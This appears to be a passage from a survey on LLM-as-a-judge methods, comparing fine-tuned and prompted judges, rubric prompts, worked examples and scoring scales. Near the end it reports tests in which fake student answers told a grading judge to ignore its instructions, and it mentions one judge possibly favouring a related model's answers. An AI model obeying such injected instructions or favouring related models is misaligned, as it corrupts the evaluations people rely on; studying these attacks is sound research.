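A model may give a poor verdict even when it has the information to make a better one. In the comparison on code, for example, the small open judges' low scores may reflect how they turned a judgment into a number as much as their ability to assess code. The finding that prompted judges on strong models agree best with people is based on written scores, so it doesn't establish the best a model could do.

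These results don't favour the other two families either. A probe is normally applied to a model that has been given a judging prompt, whereas embedding methods measure an answer's similarity to a reference. Probabilities of the text itself did badly in Lai and colleagues' tests, where GPTScore's average correlations ranged from −0.135 to 0.217, compared with 0.264 to 0.519 for written scores from the same six models. That gap is much larger than the one Murugadoss and colleagues found between perplexity and prompting.

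Choosing a better model or asking in another way can work as well as a probe. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of scoring single answers. They measured each method's average Pearson correlation with reference ratings, some of which came from GPT models. With Qwen3 14B, the mean of the score distribution reached 0.29 and a probe reached 0.48, but the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked to verify the answer reached 0.46. With Phi-4, a model of similar size, the mean of the score distribution reached 0.59 without a probe.

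Strong judges probably have less to gain from probing. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests, the lens probe raised the weakest quarter of judges from 0.50 to 0.65 and the strongest quarter from about 0.67 to 0.73. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also report that small models that write poorly have rich evaluative information in their activations. Most of the strongest judges are closed, so outside researchers can't check whether the same is true of them.

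*JudgeBreak* compares an open model's probes with a closed model's verdicts in 95 settings, including creative writing, summaries and safety. Probes on Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1%, against 70.1% for the best reward model or a GPT-5.4 judge without examples. The probes won in 43 of the 95 settings, so their higher average comes partly from large wins in a few areas, such as creative writing rated by experts. Optimizing GPT-5.4's prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks. Where annotators disagreed about quality, every method stayed near chance, and none exceeded 57% on cross-cultural preferences or creativity ratings.

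## Can a small fine-tuned judge replace a large prompted model?

Fine-tuning, unlike probing, changes a model's weights so that the model itself writes better verdicts. A small open model that judged as well as a large closed one would be cheaper to run and would let developers keep their data on their own machines. Small fine-tuned judges now come close to much larger general models at identifying the correct answer. Their agreement with people's preferences has improved less, and most still match human votes less often than a large general model does.

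### How a judge is trained

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps for fine-tuning a judge. The developer collects instructions, answers and judgments of those answers, chooses a template that turns each example into a prompt and a target output, and trains an open model on these pairs. The table shows how the developers of four early judges carried out these steps.

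| Judge | Base model | Source of the answers | Source of the training judgments | What it learned to do | Source of its test labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PandaLM | LLaMA | five models | GPT-3.5 | pick the better of two | people |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna | 11 models | GPT-4 | score two answers side by side | GPT-4 |
| Auto-J | Llama 2 Chat | human preference datasets | people | pick the better of two, or score one | people |
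| Prometheus | Llama 2 Chat | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | score one against written criteria | GPT-4 |

Model-written labels cost much less than human ones, but a judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts also learns any GPT-4 preferences that people don't share.

All four used supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the target judgment $y$ when it sees the prompt $x$. Training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

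The sum covers every token, so in a long judgment the explanation contributes far more to it than the one or two tokens that state the verdict.

Preference training uses a right judgment $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$ of the same answers. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

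Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. At the start of training, the bracketed term is zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the right judgment gains probability relative to the wrong one.

Reinforcement learning needs no written judgment to copy. The model writes several judgments of the same answers, a program compares each verdict with a known label, and training makes the better judgments more likely. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, have the judge reason and then score two answers from 1 to 10. The reward has four parts:

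- 1 point for the correct output format, with penalties for errors.
- 2 points for putting the two answers in the right order, or −1.5 for the wrong order.
- 1 point if both scores match the labels exactly, or 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to no more than 2.
- 0.2 points if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as in the labels.

Suppose the labels are 8 for the correct answer about the blood pressure drug and 3 for the wrong one. A judge that scores them 7 and 4 gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 0.6 = 3.6, and one that scores them 4 and 7 gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three of four judgments get 3.6 and one gets −0.5, each good judgment ends up with 0.58 and the bad one with −1.73.

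*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses no human labels. For 17,000 chat prompts, a model distorts the instruction and answers the distorted version, and that answer is used as the worse one in the pair. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer is a wrong solution. The judge earns a further reward only if it picks the better answer in both orders. These labels are cheap and mostly reliable, but the judge learns from them to recognize mistakes, and people often choose between two answers that have no obvious mistakes.

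### The early judges against GPT-4

Developers of the early judges reported that their models performed about as well as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, mostly on tests that resembled the models' own training data. Huang and colleagues ran each judge on the others' tests. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, except for the Prometheus test, where it gives the Pearson correlation with the labels.

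| Judge | JudgeLM test (GPT-4 labels) | Prometheus test (GPT-4 labels) | PandaLM test (human labels) | Auto-J test (human labels) | MT-Bench (human labels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLM, 7B | 82.39 | 0.398 | 68.17 | 45.3 | 48.7 |
| PandaLM, 7B | 66.44 | 0.417 | 68.97 | 40.0 | 55.2 |
| Auto-J, 13B | 77.79 | 0.614 | 72.17 | 53.6 | 51.7 |
| Prometheus, 13B | 24.58 | 0.864 | 29.03 | 16.2 | 53.2 |
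| Prometheus, grading each answer separately | 54.24 | not applicable | 45.25 | 47.8 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 84.24 | 0.742 | 75.78 | 56.9 | 66.9 |

Prometheus did better than GPT-4 on its own test but worse than guessing on JudgeLM's. It was trained only to score one answer at a time, so its output was almost useless when it was asked to choose between two. When it scored each answer separately and a program compared the scores, its accuracy more than doubled but was still 30 points below GPT-4's.

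Prometheus's score of 0.864 measures how well it imitates GPT-4's labels, because GPT-4 wrote both the labels for that test and Prometheus's training data. GPT-4's own 0.742 comes from comparing a later version of the model with the same labels, so the scores don't show that Prometheus agrees with people better than GPT-4 does. On all three tests with human labels, GPT-4 beat every fine-tuned judge, including PandaLM and Auto-J on their own tests. Auto-J was only three or four points behind on two of the three. The gap was much wider on MT-Bench, which uses multi-turn conversations, a format none of the fine-tuned judges had trained on.

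The fine-tuned judges also responded poorly to new instructions. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before the verdict, both answered in their usual format without reasoning, and their accuracy changed by less than one point. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68% to 41%, although GPT-4 also lost 11 points on that test. Auto-J was no better at spotting factual errors when the prompt specifically asked it to, but a prompt tailored to safety raised its accuracy there from 72% to 87%.

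Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned the judges into single-task classifiers. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a text classifier about 20 times smaller than a 7B model, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test and 72.3% on PandaLM's, close to or above the scores of the judges built for those tests. It fell far behind only on Auto-J's test, where many items were probably too long for it. If a model that can't write an explanation does this well, high scores on these tests mostly reflect patterns learned from the training data. Such patterns can mislead a judge on other tests, and all four judges did worse than chance on LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

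### Sending only the uncertain cases to the large model

A narrow judge can still be useful if it is possible to tell when it is out of its depth. Huang and colleagues' CascadedEval measures the small judge's confidence by the entropy of its token probabilities, averaged over the $T$ tokens of its output:

$$H=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ at position $t$. A verdict with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.20, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 has 0.69. The method subtracts the base model's entropy for the same output to isolate the confidence that comes from fine-tuning. It keeps the small judge's verdict for the more confident half of cases and sends the rest to GPT-4.

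Across four tests, the cascade raised JudgeLM's average score from 69.7% to 77.5% and Auto-J's from 69.1% to 77.2%, while GPT-4 averaged 78.9%. Sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4 would have given about 74% with either judge, so choosing the cases by confidence added roughly three points. With Auto-J, the cascade slightly beat GPT-4 on both tests with human labels. Its lower average came mostly from a safety test, on which it scored 93.9% and GPT-4 scored 98.8%.

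The cascade halves the API bill with nearly the same accuracy, but half of the data still goes to an outside company. It also cannot correct mistakes the small judge makes with high confidence.

### What happens when the answering models change?

A fine-tuned judge learns from the answers of particular models, but developers soon want to grade newer ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They sorted models into an older, weaker group that solved 17–26% of hard maths problems and a newer, stronger group that solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model, so a judge could not rely on style differences between models. A verdict counted only if the judge picked the correct solution in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

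The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on new problems for judges trained with a combination of supervised training and DPO.

| Base model | Untrained, newer answers | Trained on older answers, tested on older | Trained on older answers, tested on newer | Trained on newer answers, tested on newer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
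| Mistral Small 24B | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

Judges trained on older answers did three to six points worse on newer ones, but untrained models also lost about three to five points, so much of the drop probably comes from harder comparisons. The gain from retraining on newer answers is a better measure of how outdated the judges were. It averaged about four points across all three models and three training methods, and ranged from 0.3 to 7.6. Even when outdated, the judges in the table beat the same models without training by at least 24 points. With supervised training alone or DPO alone, the smallest lead was about 6 points.

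New questions caused more trouble than new answering models. The 24B judge trained on newer answers scored 81.3% on new answers to questions from its training set and 71.1% on unfamiliar questions. The untrained model did equally well on both sets, so the unfamiliar questions were not harder.

Retraining a judge on newer answers does little harm to its performance on older ones. On older answers, judges trained on newer answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on the older ones. Giving an old judge one extra round of training was less effective than starting again. With DPO, the extra round recovered about half of the possible gain for Llama 3.1 8B and little or none for the other two models.

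Every label here reflects correctness, so the results may not carry over to preferences. The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, whose questions depend more on knowledge.

### CompassJudger-2 and the 2026 test of Prometheus 2

Newer judges train on more varied data, partly to avoid the narrowness that Huang and colleagues found. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, mixed many judging prompts and tasks, and added ordinary instructions so that the model would not forget how to follow them. They also replaced judgments from before October 2024 with new ones from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, and kept only those whose verdict matched the human label. An extra term in the loss acts on the verdict token alone:

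$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma-\log p(\text{right verdict})+\log p(\text{wrong verdict})\big)$$

The term is zero once the right verdict's log-probability exceeds the wrong one's by the margin $\gamma$. The explanation's tokens therefore no longer dilute the training signal from the verdict.

The 7B version averaged 72.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for its base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Two much larger general models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each averaged 71.9%. The 7B version also kept its ability to follow instructions, scoring 74.5% on IFEval against 73.2% before training, while two rival 7B judges built on the same family scored 44% and 55%.

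The tie with the large models depends on RewardBench, and Zhang, Cao and colleagues themselves suspect that many models are overfitted to that benchmark. Without it, CompassJudger-2 averages 65.8%, and the two large models average 67.4% and 67.7%. Another of the four benchmarks takes its labels from a majority vote of three models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. This gives those two an advantage and means the benchmark doesn't measure agreement with people.

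Prometheus 2 can judge pairs as well as single answers and accepts custom criteria. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) compared the 7B version with untuned Qwen2.5-7B on eight sets of yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an answer was harmful or could damage a brand. Prometheus 2 did worse on every set except the one about personal information. Untuned GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96. The sets contain only 534 items in total, all labelled by one person. Still, Prometheus 2 had not trained on yes-or-no verdicts, so the result fits the early pattern of fine-tuned judges failing in unfamiliar formats. Prometheus 2 also trailed GPT-4o on code.

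### Judges trained to reason

Whitehouse and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as judges. The 70B judge improved from 65.7% to 72.9% at picking correct answers to maths, coding and knowledge questions. Its agreement with 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies, rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%, which is within the margin of error. This difference is what one would expect from training on pairs that contrast good answers with flawed ones. The 8B judge gained about four points on both tests but stayed well behind the 70B model without this training.

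Chen and colleagues report a much larger gain on human labels. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLRM-7B agreed with people 78.3% of the time, compared with 64.0% for its base model and 73.6% for the same model after supervised training on the same data. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, reached 78.7%. The 3B version of JudgeLRM reached 77.7%, and Chen and colleagues describe it as better than GPT-4, based on a GPT-4 score of 66.5% from the original PandaLM paper. Huang and colleagues measured a later GPT-4 at 75.8% on the same test, and with about 1,000 items, a two-point lead could easily be chance.

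The gain did not carry over to other data. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested JudgeLRM-7B on four benchmarks and found that it did worse than its untuned base model on three. CompassJudger-2 did much better on correctness but gained only two points on PPE, a benchmark of human votes.

The table collects the results on human labels. Whitehouse and colleagues used a different version of PPE from Qian and colleagues, so only figures within a row are comparable. Qian and colleagues' accuracies near 40% suggest that their version includes ties.

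| Fine-tuned judge | Test | Before training | After training | Best large general model in the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLRM-7B | PandaLM | 64.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| JudgeLRM-7B | PPE, Qian and colleagues | 38.1 | 37.8 | 42.9 (DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B) |
| CompassJudger-2, 7B | PPE, Qian and colleagues | 38.1 | 40.3 | 42.9 (the same) |
| J1, 8B | PPE, Whitehouse and colleagues | 56.4 | 60.3 | 68.0 (DeepSeek-R1) |
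| J1, 70B | PPE, Whitehouse and colleagues | 65.9 | 66.3 | 68.0 (DeepSeek-R1) |

Qian and colleagues' own judge is the main exception. They had several strong models judge pairs of answers separately, discuss any disagreement and pass unresolved cases to a final judge. In one example, both answers gave 16 hours as the drying time for 20 shirts, given that 5 shirts dry in 4 hours. One model chose the clearer answer, while another judged both wrong because shirts dry at the same time. After discussion, the first model's confidence fell but its verdict stayed the same, and the final judge declared a tie. The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, to write out such a discussion by itself, and used reinforcement learning to penalize discussions that turned a correct majority into a wrong verdict.

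JudgePanel scored 45.6% on PPE, almost three points above the best general model tested. On JudgeBench, which tests correctness, it scored 74.5%, compared with 67.1% for that model. It was trained on human votes from Chatbot Arena, which also supplied the votes in PPE. Learning from human votes rather than artificial errors plausibly made the difference, but Qian and colleagues give no result for untuned Qwen3-14B, so part of the lead may come from a newer base model.

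Reinforcement learning has not solved the problem of unstable verdicts either. *J4R* (2025) reports that judges trained this way still guess on difficult pairs and reverse their choice when the answers are swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) finds that most of the six fine-tuned judges it tested were more consistent than their base models, but the 3B version of JudgeLRM was less consistent. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a judge to write and run code while it evaluates, which should help most where a program can check the answer.

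### Comparisons with newer general models

Few tests compare a fine-tuned judge with a recent closed model on human labels. Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) describes one, in which the company used DPO on 5,400 preference pairs to train GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, and tested it on RewardBench 2. Crawford (2026) reports in Blockchain.News that the tuned model scored 62.63% and GPT-5.2 scored 61.62%. RewardBench 2 has only 1,865 prompts, so a lead of one point could be chance. Together AI also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells fine-tuning, and a model with 120 billion parameters is not small. Still, roughly equal accuracy at a fifteenth of the cost would be useful to anyone who judges large numbers of answers.

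Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and tested 12 prompted judges. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "first answer", "second answer" and "tie" so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 49.4, GPT-5 46.8 and the open model Qwen3-32B 46.5. Three small untuned models, with up to 8 billion parameters, scored between 21.5 and 25.8, below the 28.3 that always giving the most common human label would have scored.

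Some of that failure comes from formatting, because the small models returned a usable verdict only 63–74% of the time and every unusable one counted as an error. Fine-tuning would probably fix the formatting quickly. Mikhailov and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned judge, so their results don't show how much of the remaining gap training could close. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

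A developer can also use a larger open model without fine-tuning it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) compares two untuned judges on 320 human labels of how chatbots respond to disagreement. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, matched 82.2% of the labels, and GPT-5.4-mini matched 81.9%.

### Cost, privacy and reproducibility

A small judge is cheap to run. *FairJudge* (2026) reports that an 8B judge completed 1,000 evaluations with written reasoning in just under 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090. At the card's rated 450 watts, the run would use about 0.13 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents.

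Human labels are the larger expense. Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators an average of $25 an hour, and each comparison took about 12 minutes, so 5,400 pairs would cost $27,000 at $5 each. If a closed model charged one cent per judgment, the same money would buy 2.7 million judgments. Mikhailov and colleagues' task required written reasons on five criteria, so simple preference labels would take less time and cost less. Qian and colleagues adapted their judge to a new subject with only 200–500 labelled examples, which would cost $1,000 to $2,500 at the same rate. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that some of this expense will recur as the questions and answering models change.

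Privacy is a good reason to choose an open model but not to fine-tune one, since an untuned model also runs locally. Running a judge locally also avoids the content filters of commercial APIs. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini from their tests because filters blocked prompts that contained harmful text. Open models can still refuse to judge such text, as Llama 3.3 70B sometimes did.

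Results from open-weight judges are also easier to reproduce, because a developer can keep the same file for years, while a company may change or withdraw a closed model. Differences between runs of the same model matter less. Biskupski and Kleber ran 12 untuned judges five times each with the randomness setting at zero, and even the least stable combination of model and prompt gave matching verdicts more than 95% of the time. Small models such as Gemma 2 9B were slightly more stable than GPT-4o. However, Tiwari found with two small local judges that such stability is weak evidence of agreement with people.

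An untuned open model of 32 to 70 billion parameters is therefore the first thing to try for most developers who need a private judge. Fine-tuning a smaller model makes sense when the volume is high, the task is narrow and stable, and the trained judge does at least as well as the larger model on a few hundred human labels from that task.

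## What should the prompt contain, and on what scale should the judge score?

A developer who uses an untuned judge has to put everything about the task into the prompt. Written criteria raise agreement with people more than a reference answer does, and leaving out both lowers agreement the most. Adding longer instructions or worked examples often changes how strict a judge is more than how well it tells good answers from bad ones. Two studies from 2026 disagree about the best scale, probably in part because only one let judges give fractional scores on every scale.

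### Taking a rubric prompt apart

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, started with a full rubric prompt and removed one part at a time. The table shows the parts of such a prompt, filled in for the blood pressure example. The rubric's wording is only illustrative.

| Part of the prompt | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Write feedback based only on the rubric, then give a whole number from 1 to 5 in a fixed format |
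| Instruction | What does this drug do? |
| Response to grade | This medicine reduces hypertension |
| Reference answer, worth a 5 | The drug lowers blood pressure |
| Quality to judge | Is the answer accurate, and can a patient understand it? |
| Score 1 | Wrong about what the drug does |
| Score 2 | Too vague to show what the drug does |
| Score 3 | Accurate, but most patients would not understand it |
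| Score 4 | Accurate, but with a term some patients may not know |
| Score 5 | Accurate and in everyday words |

The last six rows are the criteria. Yamauchi and colleagues tested prompts of this kind on BIGGEN-Bench. The benchmark covers nine types of task, including reasoning and tool use, and has handwritten criteria for each item. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored every answer five times. The table gives the correlation between the average of those five scores and the human score.

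| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full prompt | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| No reference answer | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| No criteria | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria reduced both judges' agreement with human raters more than removing the reference answer did. The two parts can also partly substitute for each other, since a good answer shows some of what the criteria would spell out. Removing the reference lowered GPT-4o's agreement by only 0.028 when the prompt still had criteria, but by 0.104 when it did not. For Llama, the drop grew from 0.060 to 0.209. A developer with time to write only one should probably write the criteria.

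Llama lost more than GPT-4o every time, which suggests that weaker judges depend more on both parts. *CodeJudge* also suggests this, since GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 11 to 24 points when it judged code without a reference.

A developer who checked only whether the judge repeated its scores would have missed most of this. When both parts were removed from the prompt, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings fell by more than a quarter, but Krippendorff's alpha across its five scores fell only from 0.908 to 0.896. Llama's alpha fell a little more, from 0.806 to 0.758.

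Yamauchi and colleagues also removed some of the score descriptions. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation, though barely higher than describing all five. In the drug example, the developer could delete the three middle descriptions and let the judge place the paraphrase between the two ends. That saves work, but the descriptions of 3 and 4 may still be worth writing if an answer needs a 4 to pass.

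Criteria may also help less when one rubric covers every item. In tests without reference answers, criteria raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.15 on BIGGEN-Bench, while Murugadoss and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's correlation rose by only about 0.06 from the vaguest prompt to the best one. This comparison is loose because the datasets and models differ. But criteria written for a single item can name the exact step or fact that a good answer must contain, so they work somewhat like a reference answer, whereas a general definition of "coherence" adds little for a capable model.

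### What longer prompts change in newer judges

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and newer models might need less instruction. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 10 reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In two of its three tasks, the judges rated how positive or how toxic a sentence written by Grok 4.1 was. Ten people rated each of 501 sentences for sentiment, and 15 rated each of 521 for toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 7.

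The study combined the 10 models with three prompts and four scales, giving 120 judge designs for each rating task. The base prompt contains a single instruction and the scale. The short prompt adds more detailed instructions and three examples. The long prompt also describes every point on the scale and adds scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

On sentiment, the prompt made almost no difference. Alpha between the judges and the average human rating was 0.963 or 0.964 with all three. On toxicity it rose from 0.910 with the base prompt to 0.916 with the short one and 0.941 with the long one, and the average error fell from 0.68 points to 0.50. Most readers recognise a positive sentence without help, but it is largely a matter of convention whether a mild stereotype is a 3 or a 4 for toxicity. The human raters also agreed less about toxicity, with an alpha of 0.68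 against 0.86 for sentiment. (The judges' alphas are higher than the raters' because averaging 10 or 15 people removes most of the noise.)

The long prompt added several things at once, so it is hard to say which of them helped. The short prompt's three examples brought almost no gain on toxicity, so most of the long prompt's gain probably came from its descriptions of each point on the scale or its larger number of examples.

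In the third task, the judges checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 very hard exam questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. Each of the 10 judge models used the three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, which gave 60 designs and about 12,000 verdicts per prompt. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the number of errors and the share that were lenient, meaning the judge accepted a wrong answer.

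| Prompt | Accuracy | Errors | Share of errors that were lenient | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 96.6% | 406 | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short | 96.8% | 386 | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 475 | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

With the long prompt, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers but rejected three times as many right ones. The lenient share of their errors fell by 29 points, mostly because of the extra rejections. If the number of rejected right answers had stayed at 76, the lenient share would have fallen only to 77%.

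The long prompt is stricter as well as more detailed. It requires the judge to reject an answer if any required part is missing or the reasoning contains a critical error, even when the final answer looks plausible. A judge that follows these rules will reject some answers that match the answer key.

Whether those rejections are really errors depends on the labels, which came partly from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the 60 designs gave the same verdict, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth. This settled 553 of the 600 items, and they decided the other 47 by hand. All 60 designs agreed on 429 items, so no judge could be wrong on those, and average accuracy on another 124 had to be at least 90%. Even if every verdict on the remaining 47 had been wrong, overall accuracy would have been

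$$\frac{429+0.9\times124}{600}\approx 0.90$$

So the average accuracy of 96.5% is much less impressive than it looks. The labels are also biased against the long prompt. Only a third of the designs used it, so when it made judges stricter, the other designs could outvote them, and the stricter verdict would count as an error. On the 47 items whose labels were decided by hand, the long prompt was slightly more accurate than the base prompt (66.3% vs. 61.8%), but the prompt had no statistically significant effect there. It is still unclear whether the long prompt makes judges too strict or the base prompt leaves them too lenient.

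The effect also varied by model. The long prompt lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 98.1% to 93.7% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 97.4% to 93.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained one percentage point but was lenient under every prompt, with 97% of its errors in the answer's favour. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may favour answers from a related Gemini model.

### What worked examples do

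A worked example shows the judge an answer and the score or label that people gave it. Calderon and colleagues added four randomly chosen examples to the prompts of four GPT and Gemini models from 2024 and tested the models on five datasets. They measured the average advantage probability, which is the chance that a model's label is at least as good as a random annotator's.

Nearly all of the benefit came from SummEval, where the examples raised the advantage probability by an average of 0.28. On the other four datasets the average change was less than 0.02, and GPT-4o did worse on two of them. The examples took GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro from beating none of the SummEval annotators to beating more than half of them on average, which is enough to pass the alternative annotator test.

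The likely reason is that the SummEval experts scored consistency generously. They gave the top score 89% of the time, while most models gave it only about 30% of the time. If each example has an 89% chance of showing a top score, all four examples will show one about 63% of the time, so they reveal how generous the experts were. GPT-4o-mini's correlation with the experts also rose, from 0.49 to 0.60, but that figure covers all four qualities together. More generous consistency scores could therefore have raised it even if the model got no better at distinguishing good summaries from bad ones.

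Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, found a similar effect on strictness. They put 1,124 questions about human rights to four chatbots. Two experts divided the answers between them and labelled each one as aligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, partially aligned or misaligned. Four models then judged the clear-cut answers as aligned or misaligned, using one of three prompts:

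- The brief prompt names the Declaration and asks for a label and a rating from 1 to 9.
- The detailed prompt also lists principles such as dignity and fair trial, and sets rules for the ratings.
- The third prompt adds four examples, two for each label. One of each pair is clear and the other is borderline.

For the clear-cut answers, the table gives the weighted F1, which is the average of the two labels' F1 scores weighted by how common each label is. For 711 borderline answers that the experts had labelled partially aligned, it gives a leniency score. This score is the percentage the judge called aligned minus the percentage it called misaligned.

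| Judge | F1, brief | F1, detailed | F1, with examples | Leniency, detailed | Leniency, with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.888 | 0.890 | 0.898 | −24.6 | −17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.877 | 0.883 | 0.895 | −10.0 | −6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.877 | 0.885 | 0.881 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| Fanar 27B | 0.836 | 0.816 | 0.862 | 81.6 | 52.2 |

Switching from the brief prompt to the one with examples raised F1 by less than two points for the first three judges. The examples also made all three more lenient. With them, Gemini wrongly flagged 145 acceptable answers, down from 195, but missed 206 misaligned ones, up from 198.

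Fanar, a model from Qatar, became stricter, catching 26% of the misaligned answers with the detailed prompt and 45% with examples. Its figures are less reliable than the others because its safety filter blocked it from judging about a third of the answers, and blocked misaligned answers more often than aligned ones.

The examples brought the judges closer together without changing their order, but the strictest and most lenient were still 70 points apart. Examples are therefore a weak substitute for choosing a judge whose standard is close to the human one. The human standard here is narrow, because the same two experts wrote the questions and labelled the answers. They agreed well on the 270 answers they both labelled, with a weighted kappa of 0.80.

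A developer who adds examples should compare how often the judge and the human raters use each label, before and after adding them. Examples are most likely to help when the judge and the raters initially use the labels at very different rates, as they did for SummEval and Fanar.

### How many grades can a judge tell apart?

A scale with more grades has more boundaries that the judge must draw where human raters would. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-72B on grading students' short answers to science questions with two, three or five labels. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa from 0.51 to 0.34. The judge most often confused "correct" with "partially correct". It was also more lenient than the human graders and often gave partial credit to irrelevant answers.

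Some loss of accuracy is inevitable with five labels, because there are more ways to be wrong than with two. Merging the five labels back into "correct" and "incorrect" would show whether asking for finer grades also made the judge worse at telling correct from incorrect.

This was also a weak test of rubrics. The prompt contained the question, a reference answer and the names of the labels, but no description of what separates a correct answer from a partially correct one. The numbering in the five-label version may have made the task harder, because it did not run from best to worst: 0 meant correct, 1 contradictory, 2 partially correct, 3 irrelevant and 4 outside the subject. A rubric that defined partial credit might have done better, since criteria helped so much in Yamauchi and colleagues' tests.

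Deng and colleagues also found a risk in giving the judge a reference answer. When they replaced students' answers with the single word "solution", the judge marked 4.6% of them correct and another 5% partially correct. In one case it praised the student for explaining that two cups had the same mass because their contents had the same concentration, an explanation it had apparently taken from the reference answer. Including a few blank or nonsense answers among the test items would show how often a judge makes this mistake.

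Other kinds of interference affected the judge less. It rejected more than 90% of the fake answers in every attack, including those that told it to ignore its instructions. Replacing words with synonyms lowered its agreement with the human grades the most, but some replacements changed the meaning. One turned "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off", which the judge correctly rejected.

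### Does the range of the scale matter?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff used four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. They converted every score to the 1-to-7 scale and compared it with the human average. The table gives the mean absolute error in points and the bias, which is the absolute difference between a judge's average rating and the human average.

| Scale | Error, sentiment | Error, toxicity | Bias, sentiment | Bias, toxicity |
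| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Changing only the scale moved a judge's average rating by 0.13 points, compared with 0.11 for changing the model and 0.10 for changing the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff nevertheless call the model the main source of variation, partly because each model tended to rate either too high on both tasks or too low on both.

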